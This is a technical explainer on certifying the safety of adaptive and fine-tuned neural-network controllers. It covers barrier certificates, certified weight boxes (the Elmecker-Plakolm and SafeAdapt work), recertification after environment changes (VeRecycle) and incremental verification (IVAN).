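In the simulation with a constant disturbance, the output settled for a long time with a steady error while the gain kept growing, so the system would have looked stable to anyone watching only the output. A short test could easily miss the failure, because the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. Halving that disturbance makes the failure take four times as long.

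Instability can also develop faster, when the command or disturbance oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which this machine's response is half a cycle late. The product w·e again has a nonzero average, so the controller reacts more and more strongly to the oscillation. Because the reaction is late, it reinforces the oscillation instead of damping it. The simulated machine became unstable while the gains were still at values that would have been safe if held fixed. With a command at 8 radians per second, the response was less late and no instability appeared.

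The proofs were correct for the machines described in them, but those machines had no extra lags. A margin in a fixed policy's certificate can absorb some modelling error of this kind. With these adaptive controllers, a margin only delays the failure, because the controller keeps adapting until the margin is gone.

The control theorist Karl Johan Åström offered another explanation in a commentary published with the 1985 version of the paper. A constant command provides only enough information to determine one parameter, but the algorithm was adjusting two. The pairs of values that fit the data equally well form a line, and disturbances can push the parameters along it until the machine becomes unstable. Åström suggested using commands that vary slowly but strongly enough to determine both parameters, or switching off adaptation when the data are uninformative.

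Rohrs and colleagues agreed that richer commands can help, but warned that the tolerance these commands provide may be extremely small. In 1983 they had written that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other control methods, but by 1985 they accepted them where a known stable backup controller or another "safety net" could guarantee stability.

Even a valid stability proof may not establish a safe set. It can show that the machine stays within some distance of its reference model, but the machine could still enter an unsafe state if the reference model passes close to one. In the running example, if the reference model reaches 0.8 and the tracking error can be as large as 0.3, the machine could reach 1.1, which is inside the unsafe set.

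Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control*, say that research on adaptive control has mostly left out constraints of this kind. They use a control barrier function to keep the reference model's distance from danger larger than the current tracking error, so the buffer shrinks as the error does. They prove that the machine stays in its safe set, but they assume that its equations are known except for some constant parameters. Fast lags missing from those equations would invalidate their proof too.

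### A neural network that learned in flight

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System put online-learning neural networks on a heavily modified F-15. The networks were meant to keep a damaged aircraft controllable by adapting to its changed aerodynamics. In 2006, they learned in real time during flights in which engineers simulated failures, such as a frozen tail surface.

Testing the network's weights before take-off could not show whether the network was safe, because the weights would be different a few minutes later. The engineers could test the software that changed the weights, and they could limit the harm it might do. NASA planned to run the software on a ground test bench first, then fly it only in a limited range of conditions.

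The aircraft also had separate software for ordinary flight. Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* lists a "conventional mode" for the primary flight control system and an "enhanced mode" for research, both written by Boeing. Another organisation wrote the neural network software, and NASA's Dryden centre was responsible for flight safety. The learning algorithms ran on a separate research processor that had no redundant copy (Larson, Burken and colleagues call it "single-string" in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*).

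Keeping a conventional controller as a backup can reduce how much must be proved about the network. Suppose a learning controller in the running example can choose any action between −1 and 1, so it moves the state by at most 0.1 per step. A monitor checks the state at every step and switches to the old policy, u = −x, whenever |x| exceeds 0.8. |x| can then reach at most 0.9 before the old policy takes over and brings the state back. This holds for any weights the network might learn. But if the monitor checks only every second step, |x| can reach 1, which is unsafe.

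The argument therefore depends on the speed of the monitor, the limits on the actions, and a backup that works from whatever state the learning controller leaves the system in. A simulated failure is easier to manage than real damage because engineers can end it, while real damage may also disable the backup. The X-15 shows the danger of relying on a person to switch to the backup. Adams had a way to disengage the adaptive system, but he was struggling with several malfunctions at once.

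The F-15 flights continued with more demanding tests. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* covers adaptation to an aircraft that engineers had deliberately made less stable in pitch. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes improvements to the network after earlier flights had shown potential for better performance. These tests are evidence of how the network handled particular failures under particular flight conditions. They don't prove that every set of weights it could learn would be safe, so using it in new conditions would require either more evidence about the network or a backup that engineers had shown to work in those conditions.

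## Can fine-tuning be confined to changes certified in advance?

NASA could not test the F-15's in-flight network weights before take-off. A *certified parameter region* would avoid this problem. It is a set of possible settings of a network's weights, each proved to meet a given requirement. Developers can accept any update that ends inside the set without checking that requirement again.

In the running example, the region is simple enough to work out by hand. Let the policy be u = −Kx, with a single weight K that was trained to 1 and that fine-tuning may change. The next state is (1 − 0.1K)x, so the step condition is |1 − 0.1K|·|x| − 0.8 ≤ 0.9|x| − 0.72. This holds for every |x| < 1 exactly when |1 − 0.1K| ≤ 0.98, or 0.2 ≤ K ≤ 19.8. The range includes u = −3x, which kept the certificate valid but failed the margin test on policy outputs. It excludes u = 0 and u = +0.5x. If fine-tuning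 produces K = −0.5, developers can use the nearest certified value, K = 0.2, and the system remains provably safe.

A neural network has too many weights for anyone to solve for the region this way. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for finding a usable part of it.

### Locally invariant domains

Let θ be the network's current weights, and let φ(θ, x, y) score its behaviour on an input x whose correct answer is y, with lower scores being better. In the experiments, φ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is the error rate. A *locally invariant domain* is a connected set T of possible weights that contains θ and meets one condition:

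- for every θ′ in T, the average of φ(θ′, x, y) over the original task's data distribution is at most δ.

With δ = 0.1, every network in T answers at least 90% of the original task's inputs correctly. The definition places no condition on the new training data, so this guarantee holds even if someone fine-tunes the model on useless or malicious data, as long as the weights stay in T. The definition doesn't guarantee that any network in T does well on the new task.

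T contains the current weights θ, so θ must already meet the requirement. The set containing only θ then qualifies but permits no updates, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest set they can certify.

The requirement applies only to an average, so it is weaker than a barrier certificate's step condition. A policy that acts correctly in 99% of sampled states could still crash in the remaining 1%.

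### Interval bound propagation over weights

The full set of acceptable weights usually has an irregular shape, so developers use the method to find a box inside it. The box gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. To certify the box, developers need to know the worst output that any weights in it could produce on a given input.

*Interval bound propagation* bounds this by passing ranges instead of single numbers through the network. If the input is 2 and the first weight is between 0.9 and 1.1, the first neuron's value is between 1.8 and 2.2. If the next weight is also between 0.9 and 1.1, the output is between 1.62 and 2.42. Common activation functions never decrease as their input grows, so the program only needs to apply them to the two ends of each range.

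For a classifier, the worst case gives the correct class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. If the correct class still has the highest score, every network in the box classifies that input correctly. The calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once.

The bounds are sound but can be loose. Suppose the first neuron, with its range of 1.8 to 2.2, feeds two others through weights of 1.9 to 2.1 and 0.9 to 1.1, and the output is the difference between those two. Their ranges are 3.42 to 4.62 and 1.62 to 2.42, so interval bound propagation gives the difference a range of 1.00 to 3.00. The true range is only 1.44 to 2.64, because the first neuron can't be 1.8 for one successor and 2.2 for the other. The method ignores such dependencies between neurons at every layer, so the bounds get looser as networks become deeper and wider.

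### Enlarging the box

Widening the range of one weight often means narrowing another's. Suppose the policy in the running example gains a second weight and becomes u = −Kx + b. One valid box has K between 1 and 19 and b between −0.8 and 0.8. Another has K between 0.5 and 19.5, but b only between −0.3 and 0.3. The first box has more than twice the area, but only the second includes K = 0.5, which a new task might require.

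For a neural network, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use gradient steps to search for a large box. They score each box by its size plus λ·(δ − E), where E is the interval bound on the box's average error. The multiplier λ rises when E exceeds δ, which makes later steps shrink the box, and falls when E is below δ, which lets the box grow.

Accuracy changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The method therefore searches using the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, then checks the finished box against actual accuracy. The search may miss the largest valid box, but any box that passes the final check is valid.

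In one test, the boxes were still growing after 1,000 steps, but the ones that left the most room to learn a second task appeared early. Later growth seemed to be mainly in weights with little effect on the output, while the weights needed for the new task stayed almost fixed. The method now saves boxes throughout the search and chooses between them when the new task arrives.

Knowing something about the second task in advance helps a lot. In a test on handwritten digits, accuracy on that task averaged 20% with an ordinary box. Using a few examples of the task to choose which 82.5% of the weights to freeze raised the average to 73%, though results varied widely between runs. Without those examples, the best versions of the same approach reached about 39%.

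### Projecting updates, and keeping several tasks

Once developers have a box, they can *project* any proposed update onto it by moving each out-of-range weight to the nearest end of its range. This works with any training algorithm, because the guarantee depends only on the final weights. It also works for a fine-tuning adapter if developers merge the adapter into the original weights before projecting. They can project once at the end of training, but projecting after every training step lets the other weights adjust to the limits.

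A box certified for one task guarantees nothing about another. If a model learns a second task and must remain good at both, its later weights have to lie in both tasks' boxes, so developers project the weights onto the intersection. For example, if K is certified between 0.2 and 19.8 for one task and between 0.1 and 5 for a second, only values from 0.2 to 5 are certified for both.

Intersecting boxes is easy because each weight can be handled separately, but intersecting regions of arbitrary shape is NP-hard. Even with boxes, the intersection can only shrink as tasks accumulate. Developers who have kept examples from the old tasks can instead compute a new box for all the tasks, centred on the current weights. This box may extend beyond the old ones.

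The idea of confining later training to nested boxes comes from InterContiNet, an earlier algorithm that Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*. InterContiNet starts with a wide box and shrinks it until enough training examples are guaranteed to stay correctly classified. In one test on pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. Because the box had to preserve 95% of that accuracy, later training could not push it below about 90.5%.

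When the box had to preserve only 5%, the guarantee was almost useless, but actual accuracy on the first task stayed above 90%. The guarantee uses loose bounds to cover the worst weights in the box, and ordinary training was not optimizing for those weights.

Wołczyk and colleagues note that they compute their guarantees on the training set, so accuracy on new inputs could be lower. They also had to avoid *batch normalisation*, a common component that rescales signals using running averages, because nobody can bound in advance how those averages will change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a correction for sampling error and try to make the box as large as possible, whereas InterContiNet only requires it to be valid. They report that InterContiNet's boxes tend to shrink until they leave almost no room for learning.

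### How one sample can certify every update

A box contains infinitely many networks, but developers can test the box as a whole on a finite set of examples. They count an example as a failure if the interval bounds can't rule out that some network in the box gets it wrong. Testing only the updated network isn't enough, because training may have produced weights that suit those examples but fail on others.

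1. For a fixed box, each possible example either passes or fails, so the box has a single true failure rate.
2. A random sample of examples gives an estimate of that rate.
3. A network in the box can be wrong only on examples that fail, so its error rate is at most the box's failure rate.

A single estimate therefore covers every update inside the box, including updates that somebody chose after seeing the sample. But the estimate is conservative. Suppose a box contains two networks, the sample has two examples, and each network gets a different example wrong. Each network is right half the time, but the box fails on both examples. Wołczyk and colleagues prove that, in general, the average of each example's worst error across the box is never smaller than the highest average error of any one network in it.

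The estimate also needs an allowance for bad luck in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, supplies it. With N independent examples and confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate exceeds the sample's by at most √(ln(1/β) / 2N). For 10,000 examples and 99% confidence:

- ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.61
- 4.61 / 20,000 ≈ 0.00023
- √0.00023 ≈ 0.015, or about 1.5 percentage points.

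To certify 90% accuracy, the box therefore has to pass for about 91.5% of the sample. Halving this allowance of about 1.5 percentage points requires four times as many examples.

This calculation assumes that the box was fixed before the sample was examined. If developers use the same examples to enlarge the box, the inequality no longer applies. As an extreme example, suppose there are 10,000 equally common kinds of input, and each depends on a different weight. A random sample of 10,000 inputs will miss about 37% of the kinds. The search can widen the ranges of the corresponding weights without limit, since this affects no example in the sample. The box then has no failures on the sample, but it contains networks that are wrong on about 37% of all inputs, far more than the allowed 1.5 points.

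Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for data held out from training, but not for a separate sample held out from the enlargement step. Developers can fix this by choosing the box with one sample and certifying it with a fresh one.

Developers who save several boxes and want to choose between them later need another correction. They can divide β by the number of boxes so that all the certificates hold at once with 99% confidence. With ten boxes, this raises the allowance from 1.5 to about 1.9 points.

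### SafeAdapt: certified updates for a policy

Sampling is harder to justify for a policy, because changing the policy also changes which states it visits, so examples gathered under the old policy may not represent the states the new one will visit. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) avoids this problem by checking every state in which the policy could make a dangerous choice.

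Their method starts from labels that mark an action as unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. A state with at least one unsafe action is *safety-critical*. In Frozen Lake, a standard test problem, an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole, so moving towards an adjacent hole is unsafe. The method assumes that every safety-critical state also has at least one safe action, which is close to the condition for a control barrier function. Under this assumption, an agent that starts outside the holes and always picks a safe action never falls into one.

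The policy gives each action a probability and takes the most probable one. To certify a box, Anisimov and colleagues need to prove that this action is safe in every safety-critical state, whatever weights the policy has within the box. They work with the total probability of the safe actions, because it changes smoothly with the weights. If a state has k safe actions and their total probability is above k/(k + 1), the most probable action must be safe:

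1. At least one safe action has a probability above 1/(k + 1), because the average safe action does.
2. The unsafe actions have less than 1/(k + 1) between them, so none of them can be the most probable.

With three safe actions, for example, the threshold is 75%. The test is sound, but it rejects some safe policies. If the only safe action has a probability of 25% and four unsafe actions have 18.75% each, the policy chooses the safe action but misses the 50% threshold.

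The program then widens a box around the trained weights as long as it can use interval bounds to prove that the condition holds in every safety-critical state. Centring the box on the trained weights simplifies the search but makes the box smaller than it could otherwise be. In the running example, the largest box centred on K = 1 and b = 0 has K between 0.6 and 1.4 and b between −0.4 and 0.4.

Finally, the policy learns the new task by *reinforcement learning* (trial and error guided by rewards). After every update, the program clips each weight back into its range, so every version of the policy chooses safely on the original task. This guarantee is not probabilistic, because the list of states is complete.

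Anisimov and colleagues compared the box with unconstrained fine-tuning and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for the original task. A large enough reward can outweigh this penalty. They tested all three methods on a four-by-four Frozen Lake where the holes moved between tasks, and on Poisoned Apple, a grid where the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones. The results below show safety on the original task after fine-tuning, averaged over 10 random seeds.

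| Fine-tuning method | Frozen Lake: safe choices in critical states | Frozen Lake: safe trajectories | Poisoned Apple: safe choices in critical states | Poisoned Apple: safe trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Soft penalty | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Certified box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On Frozen Lake, all three methods solved the new task in every run. After free fine-tuning, the policy chose safely in 88% of the critical states, but only 10% of trajectories were safe, because a single unsafe choice is enough to send the agent into the water.

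Poisoned Apple is weaker evidence for the box. The policies from the other two methods chose unsafe actions in some states, but they didn't reach those states when run, so every trajectory was safe. The box would have mattered if the agent had started somewhere else. The policies from all three methods also completed the new task.

On a separate set of Frozen Lake layouts, up to eight by eight, confining the policy to the box again kept every trajectory on the original task safe. No trajectories were safe after free fine-tuning, and between 10% and 30% were safe with the soft penalty. But on the largest layout, the policy confined to the box solved the new task in only 88% of runs, while the others solved it in 100%.

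### What SafeAdapt leaves unproved

The guarantee covers only the original task. On the new lake the holes are in different places, and the agent may fall into them during and after training. The guarantee also requires the labels to remain correct. If the original lake became more slippery, an action labeled safe could carry the agent into a hole.

Exhaustive checking requires a finite list of states and actions, so it can't be used for machines such as drones. A barrier certificate for a drone would need bounds that hold for every state in a region and all weights in a box at once. Neither Anisimov and colleagues nor Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this.

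The proof also assumes that the policy always takes its most probable action. Reinforcement learning agents normally explore by choosing actions at random according to their probabilities. A state with three safe actions can pass the 75% threshold while the unsafe action still has a probability of nearly 25%. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent that continues to explore on the original task.

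With a lake of only 16 squares, developers could simply check the finished policy in every critical state, or use a filter to block unsafe actions. Anisimov and colleagues object that a filter may hide the fact that the policy has forgotten how to behave safely, and that checking after each update can take a lot of computation. These are good reasons to want a certified box, but they matter most in systems much larger than the ones in these experiments.

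### Deep networks and language models

In a deep network, uncertainty about an early weight passes through every later layer, where interval bounds overestimate it further. The search therefore tends to give later layers wide ranges and early layers very narrow ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that in a deep enough network, the early layers can become effectively frozen.

Their experiments mostly avoid the difficulty. They trained a whole network on the handwritten digits, but it had only two convolutional layers and one dense layer. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used a pre-trained 18-layer network and tuned only its last layer after the first task.

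The language tests used large models, which were kept fixed, to turn text into lists of numbers. Only a single linear layer on top, which detected hate speech or judged sentiment, was trained and updated. The certified accuracy on the original data was often high enough to be useful, with little loss of performance on the new data. An activation probe presents the opposite problem, because the language model changes while the probe stays the same.

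Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the publisher of a language model could let customers fine-tune it within a region that preserves its alignment. Their method would apply in principle, but evidence from a linear layer is weak evidence that the region would leave room for useful changes to a full language model. The publisher would also have to control the training, since customers who hold the weights can skip the projection that keeps updates inside the region. And a guarantee about average behaviour on a sample of prompts would not cover an attacker who searches for the worst prompt.

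*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) lists several other methods for language models, which confine fine-tuning updates to directions meant to preserve safety. In one such method, from *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), developers record a layer's inputs while the model refuses a set of harmful prompts. They then remove from each weight update the parts that would noticeably change the layer's output on those inputs. This adds very little computation, so it suits large models better than interval bounds do. But it preserves behaviour only approximately, and only on prompts like the recorded ones. Unlike a certified box, this method alone does not bound the error on new examples from the same distribution.

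### Changes that regulators approve beforehand

Medical-device law has a counterpart to the certified region. Under 21 U.S.C. § 360e–4, a manufacturer can change an approved device without a further application if the change is consistent with a *predetermined change control plan* that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved. The device must be safe and effective without the changes, much as the starting weights must meet the requirement in a certified region. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The 2024 version also recommends test data independent of the training and tuning data, and treats a failure to meet the plan's performance criteria as a possible deviation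 from the plan. Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. A change that the provider determined in advance and documented at the initial conformity assessment is not a substantial modification and needs no new assessment. An FDA plan still requires the manufacturer to test each modified version, whereas a certified region would make a new test unnecessary for the one property it covers.

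## How much of an old proof can be reused after a change?

A certified parameter region helps only with updates that engineers prepared for. Some changes are unexpected, such as water spilled on a warehouse floor, and engineers may retrain a network without having certified a region first. They then need *recertification*, which means establishing a valid certificate again after the change. Starting from scratch can take about 15 minutes even for a simulated robot that only moves between two rooms, and it can fail. Much of the old proof often still applies, but how much depends on what changed.

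### Changed dynamics in a known region

Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, consider a robot in a warehouse with nine rooms. The floor is slippery, so the same action can have different results. No certificate can promise that such a robot will always succeed, but it can promise a minimum probability ρ of success. A *probabilistic reach-avoid certificate* proves that the robot will reach a target without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least ρ. It is a function C that is never negative and meets three conditions:

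- C(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state x;
- C(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) for every unsafe state x;
- at every state outside the target, either C falls by at least some fixed amount on average in the next step, or C(x) is already at least 1/(1 − ρ).

The level 1/(1 − ρ) is about 8.33 for ρ = 0.88. C starts at 1 or less and doesn't rise on average, so it has at most a 12% chance of ever reaching 8.33, because a higher chance would push its average above 1. If C stays below that level, it keeps falling on average until the robot reaches the target, and it can't fall forever because it is never negative. The robot therefore succeeds with probability at least 88%.

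Now suppose someone spills water in one room. Lutz and colleagues assume that the engineers know which states the water affects, but not what it does there. The robot might skid, stop, or carry on as before. Let c be the lowest value of C anywhere in the affected region. The engineers can work out a new guarantee ρ′ from c alone:

1. Outside the region, the robot moves as before and C is the same function, so C still falls on average.
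2. Inside the region, C may no longer fall. The third condition excuses this wherever C is at least 1/(1 − ρ′), so the engineers need 1/(1 − ρ′) ≤ c, or ρ′ ≤ 1 − 1/c.
3. Reducing ρ to ρ′ lowers the level that C must reach on the unsafe states, so the second condition still holds. The first condition doesn't involve ρ.

The reclaimed probability is therefore min(ρ, 1 − 1/c). Lutz and colleagues prove that this certificate can't guarantee more without further information about the change. If the robot got stuck in the water, C would stop falling there, and the engineers would need the excuse in step 2.

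In their example, the robot has to get from room 4 to room 5, and the certificate originally guaranteed success with probability 0.88. After a change in room 2, which is next to room 5, the guarantee drops to 0.70 (c ≈ 3.33, since 1 − 1/3.33 = 0.70). It drops because the old certificate shows that the robot enters room 2 on at most 30% of trips, and the calculation counts all of those trips as failures. The robot's real chance of success may not have dropped.

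If c is 1 or less, no useful guarantee remains. This always happens when the affected region contains an initial state, because C is at most 1 there.

Finding the exact minimum of a neural network is hard, so VeRecycle divides the region into small cells and uses interval bound propagation to find a lower bound on c. This bound is sound but may be lower than necessary. VeRecycle also computes an upper bound on c, which engineers can use to check whether smaller cells could give them the guarantee they want. If not, they need to retrain the certificate or learn more about the change.

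Lutz and colleagues tested VeRecycle on 63 tasks, each pairing one of nine trips between neighbouring rooms with a change in one of seven rooms. They compared it with a standard certification method that treated the changed room as unsafe and assumed the robot would get stuck there. The averages below cover five random seeds.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| VeRecycle | 0.33 | 0.59 |
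| Standard check of VeRecycle's answer | 9.22 | 0.59 |
| Standard method, starting from the old certificate | 191.73 | 0.62 |
| Standard method, starting from scratch | 918.96 | 0.51 |

VeRecycle was nearly 2,800 times faster than starting from scratch and gave a better guarantee on average. Refining the old certificate raised the average guarantee to 0.62, so the old certificate was not the best possible one. The results varied a lot between tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.35.

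Some of the lost probability comes from certificates that are lower than necessary in rooms the robot doesn't need to visit. The three conditions allow this, and it does no harm until one of those rooms changes. Only two of the nine trips had certificates without this problem, and on those VeRecycle slightly outperformed the refined certificates, 0.65 to 0.64. Lutz and colleagues suggest training certificates with later reuse in mind.

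The robot can also take a different route. To get from room 0 to room 8, it originally went through rooms 1, 2 and 5, using a separate certified policy for each leg. After the spill in room 2, the guarantee for this route fell to zero. VeRecycle recalculated the guarantee for every leg in the building without retraining any policy or certificate, and a standard shortest-path program found the route whose leg guarantees had the highest product. The new route goes through rooms 3, 4 and 7 and has a guarantee of 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62, or about 0.34.

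Averaged over changes in seven different rooms, the best route's guarantee was 0.38 with VeRecycle, 0.42 with refined certificates and 0.20 with certificates trained from scratch. VeRecycle did worst when the change was in one of the two rooms next to the target, room 8. Its guarantee was then only 0.24, compared with 0.40 for refinement, because the change weakened both final legs into room 8 and the robot could not avoid them.

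### A new obstacle

When a new obstacle appears, Lv and colleagues draw a box around it and keep the old policy and barrier function B outside the box. Inside the box, they look for a local barrier function B_new and change the policy if necessary. The combined certificate V equals B outside the box and α·B_new inside it, where α is a positive constant.

B_new has to meet the usual three barrier conditions inside the box, with the states where the system can enter the box as its initial states. The remaining problem is the steps that cross the edge. For safety alone, it would be enough that B_new ≤ 0 after every entry and B ≤ 0 after every exit. Lv and colleagues impose stricter conditions, so that V satisfies an ordinary step condition everywhere:

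- **On entry:** α × (the highest B_new just after entry) ≤ λ × (the lowest B just before entry).
- **On exit:** the highest B just after exit ≤ λ′ × α × (the lowest B_new just before exit).

Here λ′ is the constant in the step condition inside the box. For example, let λ = λ′ = 0.9, and suppose B can be as low as −0.5 just before entry. Then α·B_new must be at most −0.45 just after entry. If B_new can be as high as −0.3 there, α must be at least 1.5. With α = 1.5, if B_new can be as low as −0.4 just before exit, B must be at most −0.54 just after exit. A larger α makes the entry condition easier to meet but the exit condition harder. Both conditions are conservative because they compare the worst values on each side, even if no single step connects them.

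To find B_new, Lv and colleagues try the cheapest repair first:

1. They keep the policy and every layer of an existing certificate network except the last. The network's output is then a weighted sum of fixed features, so the barrier conditions at each point of a grid are linear inequalities in the weights. A linear program finds weights that satisfy all of them, or reports how large the remaining violation is. Margins at the grid points cover the states between them.
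2. If some violation remains, they adjust the policy inside the box to reduce it, and solve the linear program again after each adjustment.
3. If this takes too long, they train a new policy and a new certificate for the box alone.

They then bound the set of states in which the system can cross the edge of the box, and check the entry and exit conditions there.

The tests covered four simulated control problems, including a pendulum and a car climbing a hill. Five new obstacles were added to each problem, one after another. All 20 repairs succeeded, but they reduced the policy's reward by an average of 16.2%. Adjusting the last layer was enough in 15 cases, three more needed a change of policy, and two needed local retraining. After the first obstacle, each repair took between 11 and 86 seconds.

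Retraining the whole policy and certificate succeeded within two hours in only three of the 20 cases, each time for the first obstacle. Repair was 17.3 times faster on average in those three cases, but the individual speedups were about 22, 26 and 3.5 times, so the average is a poor guide to other problems. The 17 failures are stronger evidence that repair is worthwhile, though they could partly reflect the retraining method. Lv and colleagues did try two higher learning rates, but retraining failed every time with both.

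The original certificate was not always a useful starting point for repair. For the car and the pendulum, attempts to adapt it to a box timed out for all five obstacles, so Lv and colleagues trained a local certificate for the first obstacle and adapted that one for the other four. The original proof still covered the space outside the boxes.

The size of the box also matters. For the car's third obstacle, shrinking the box to 0.6 times its normal size made repair impossible. At normal size, adjusting the last layer took 12 seconds. At 1.2 times normal size, the policy had to change too, and the repair took 95 seconds. At 1.4 times, only local retraining worked, and the retraining by itself took about 400 seconds.

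An alternative is to leave the policy unchanged and use a safety filter near the obstacle. This avoids the repair but adds computing time to every run. Lv and colleagues timed both methods over 200 runs with one new obstacle. On their first benchmark, the repair took 67.9 seconds and the filter took 269.8 seconds in total, so the filter's total time would exceed the repair's after about 50 runs. For the pendulum, this would take about 130 runs. A filter is therefore the better choice for an obstacle that will soon be gone.

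### Why local methods don't cover fine-tuning

VeRecycle keeps the policy fixed, and Lv and colleagues change it only inside a box. But ordinary fine-tuning changes weights that the network uses in many states, so an update meant to improve the robot's behaviour in one room will usually alter its actions in the others, at least slightly.

Engineers could still try VeRecycle's formula after fine-tuning, because the third condition depends only on where the system goes next. A new action in a state therefore affects the proof in the same way as new dynamics there. But if fine-tuning changed the action in even one initial state, the affected region would contain a state with C ≤ 1, and the formula would reclaim nothing. Localized repair would need a box covering almost the whole state space, which would make it the global retraining that mostly failed.

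The experiments therefore don't show that a certificate remains valid after ordinary fine-tuning. The methods would help with an update that changes the policy only within a known region, such as a separate new policy for one room.

### Reusing a verifier's case splits

After ordinary fine-tuning, the step condition needs a new proof across the whole region, but the old proof can make the new one easier to find. *Incremental verification* does this by reusing information from the verification of an earlier network.

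Many verifiers split a problem into cases. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. If its input could be either, the verifier can bound the output only loosely. When the bounds are too loose to prove the requirement, the verifier picks one of these neurons and handles the positive and negative cases separately. The neuron is linear in each case, so the bounds get tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every neuron it splits on.

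*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IVAN, a tool that starts with the final cases from the old network's proof. These cases still cover every possible input, however the weights changed. IVAN reuses the cases but not the old results for them. It checks each case again on the new network and splits further where necessary, so it is sound for updates of any size.

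In a small example, verifying the updated network from scratch takes nine bound calculations, one for each of five final cases and four intermediate ones. Starting from the old proof's final cases skips the intermediate ones, leaving five calculations. IVAN also records how much each split improved the bounds on the old network and removes splits that hardly helped, which reduces the number to three.

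Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on image classifiers, which were required to give the same answer after small changes to the pixels. They updated each network by rounding its weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers, and separately by adding random noise to every weight. The table shows IVAN's speed relative to starting from scratch, so a number below 1 means reuse was slower.

| Network | Neurons | 16-bit rounding | 8-bit rounding | 2% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
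|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, standard | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The savings were largest on hard problems. At best, IVAN reduced a tree from 345 cases to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. On a set of 300-neuron networks for aircraft collision avoidance, it was 9.5 times faster after 16-bit rounding and 3.1 times faster after 8-bit rounding.

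With 10% noise, reusing the old proof was slower than starting from scratch on four of the five image networks. On the largest network, it was already slower at 5%. The old proof's splits no longer suit the new network, so the verifier spends time on unnecessary cases.

Ugare and colleagues argue that even 2% noise on every weight is a larger overall change than fine-tuning usually makes. If so, reusing old proofs should often help after fine-tuning. But noise is an imperfect substitute for fine-tuning, because training changes many weights in a coordinated way, which could alter a network's behaviour more than random noise of the same size.

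The speed-ups might also differ for a barrier certificate, where the verifier has to handle the policy, the dynamics and B together. The idea should still work for verifiers that split the state space instead of the neurons, like the one Vertovec and colleagues used for control barrier functions, because the old regions still cover every state after retraining.

### Keeping the old conclusion

If an update is small enough, engineers can keep the old conclusion without checking each case again. Ugare and colleagues derive a limit for updates that change only the last layer. Suppose the requirement is that some weighted sum of the outputs is at least zero, and the old proof shows that it is at least m. Let η be the maximum length of the last layer's input vector, q the length of the vector of coefficients in the sum, and δ the size of the update (the square root of the sum of the squared weight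 changes). The weighted sum can fall by at most q·δ·η, so the requirement still holds if δ ≤ m/(q·η). For example, if m = 0.5, q = 1 and η = 10, δ can be up to 0.05.

*Differential verification*, the method behind ReluDiff, allows changes in any layer. The old conclusion still holds if its margin is larger than the proven difference between the two networks' outputs. Ugare and colleagues suggest using IVAN with ReluDiff to speed up the comparison when engineers have several updated versions to check.

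Engineers can also reuse the ranges that a verifier computed for neurons inside the old network. Suppose the old proof showed that the output is acceptable whenever a group of neurons stays within certain ranges. If an update changes only the layers before that group, engineers only need to check that the neurons still stay within those ranges. Cheng and Yan's *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) reuses ranges of this kind. Ugare and colleagues note that its method handles only fully connected networks and requirements on the last linear layer. FANC, an earlier tool by three of IVAN's developers, transfers proof templates between similar networks. It covers a few types of requirement, such as resistance to altered patches of an image, and works with verifiers that can fail to prove a true claim.

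### Conflicts that depend on the weights

More recent work shows that some parts of a proof can be reused only if the weights stay the same. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) saves combinations of neuron states that the verifier has ruled out, called *conflicts*. When the verifier later checks a smaller set of inputs, it can skip any case that contains a saved conflict.

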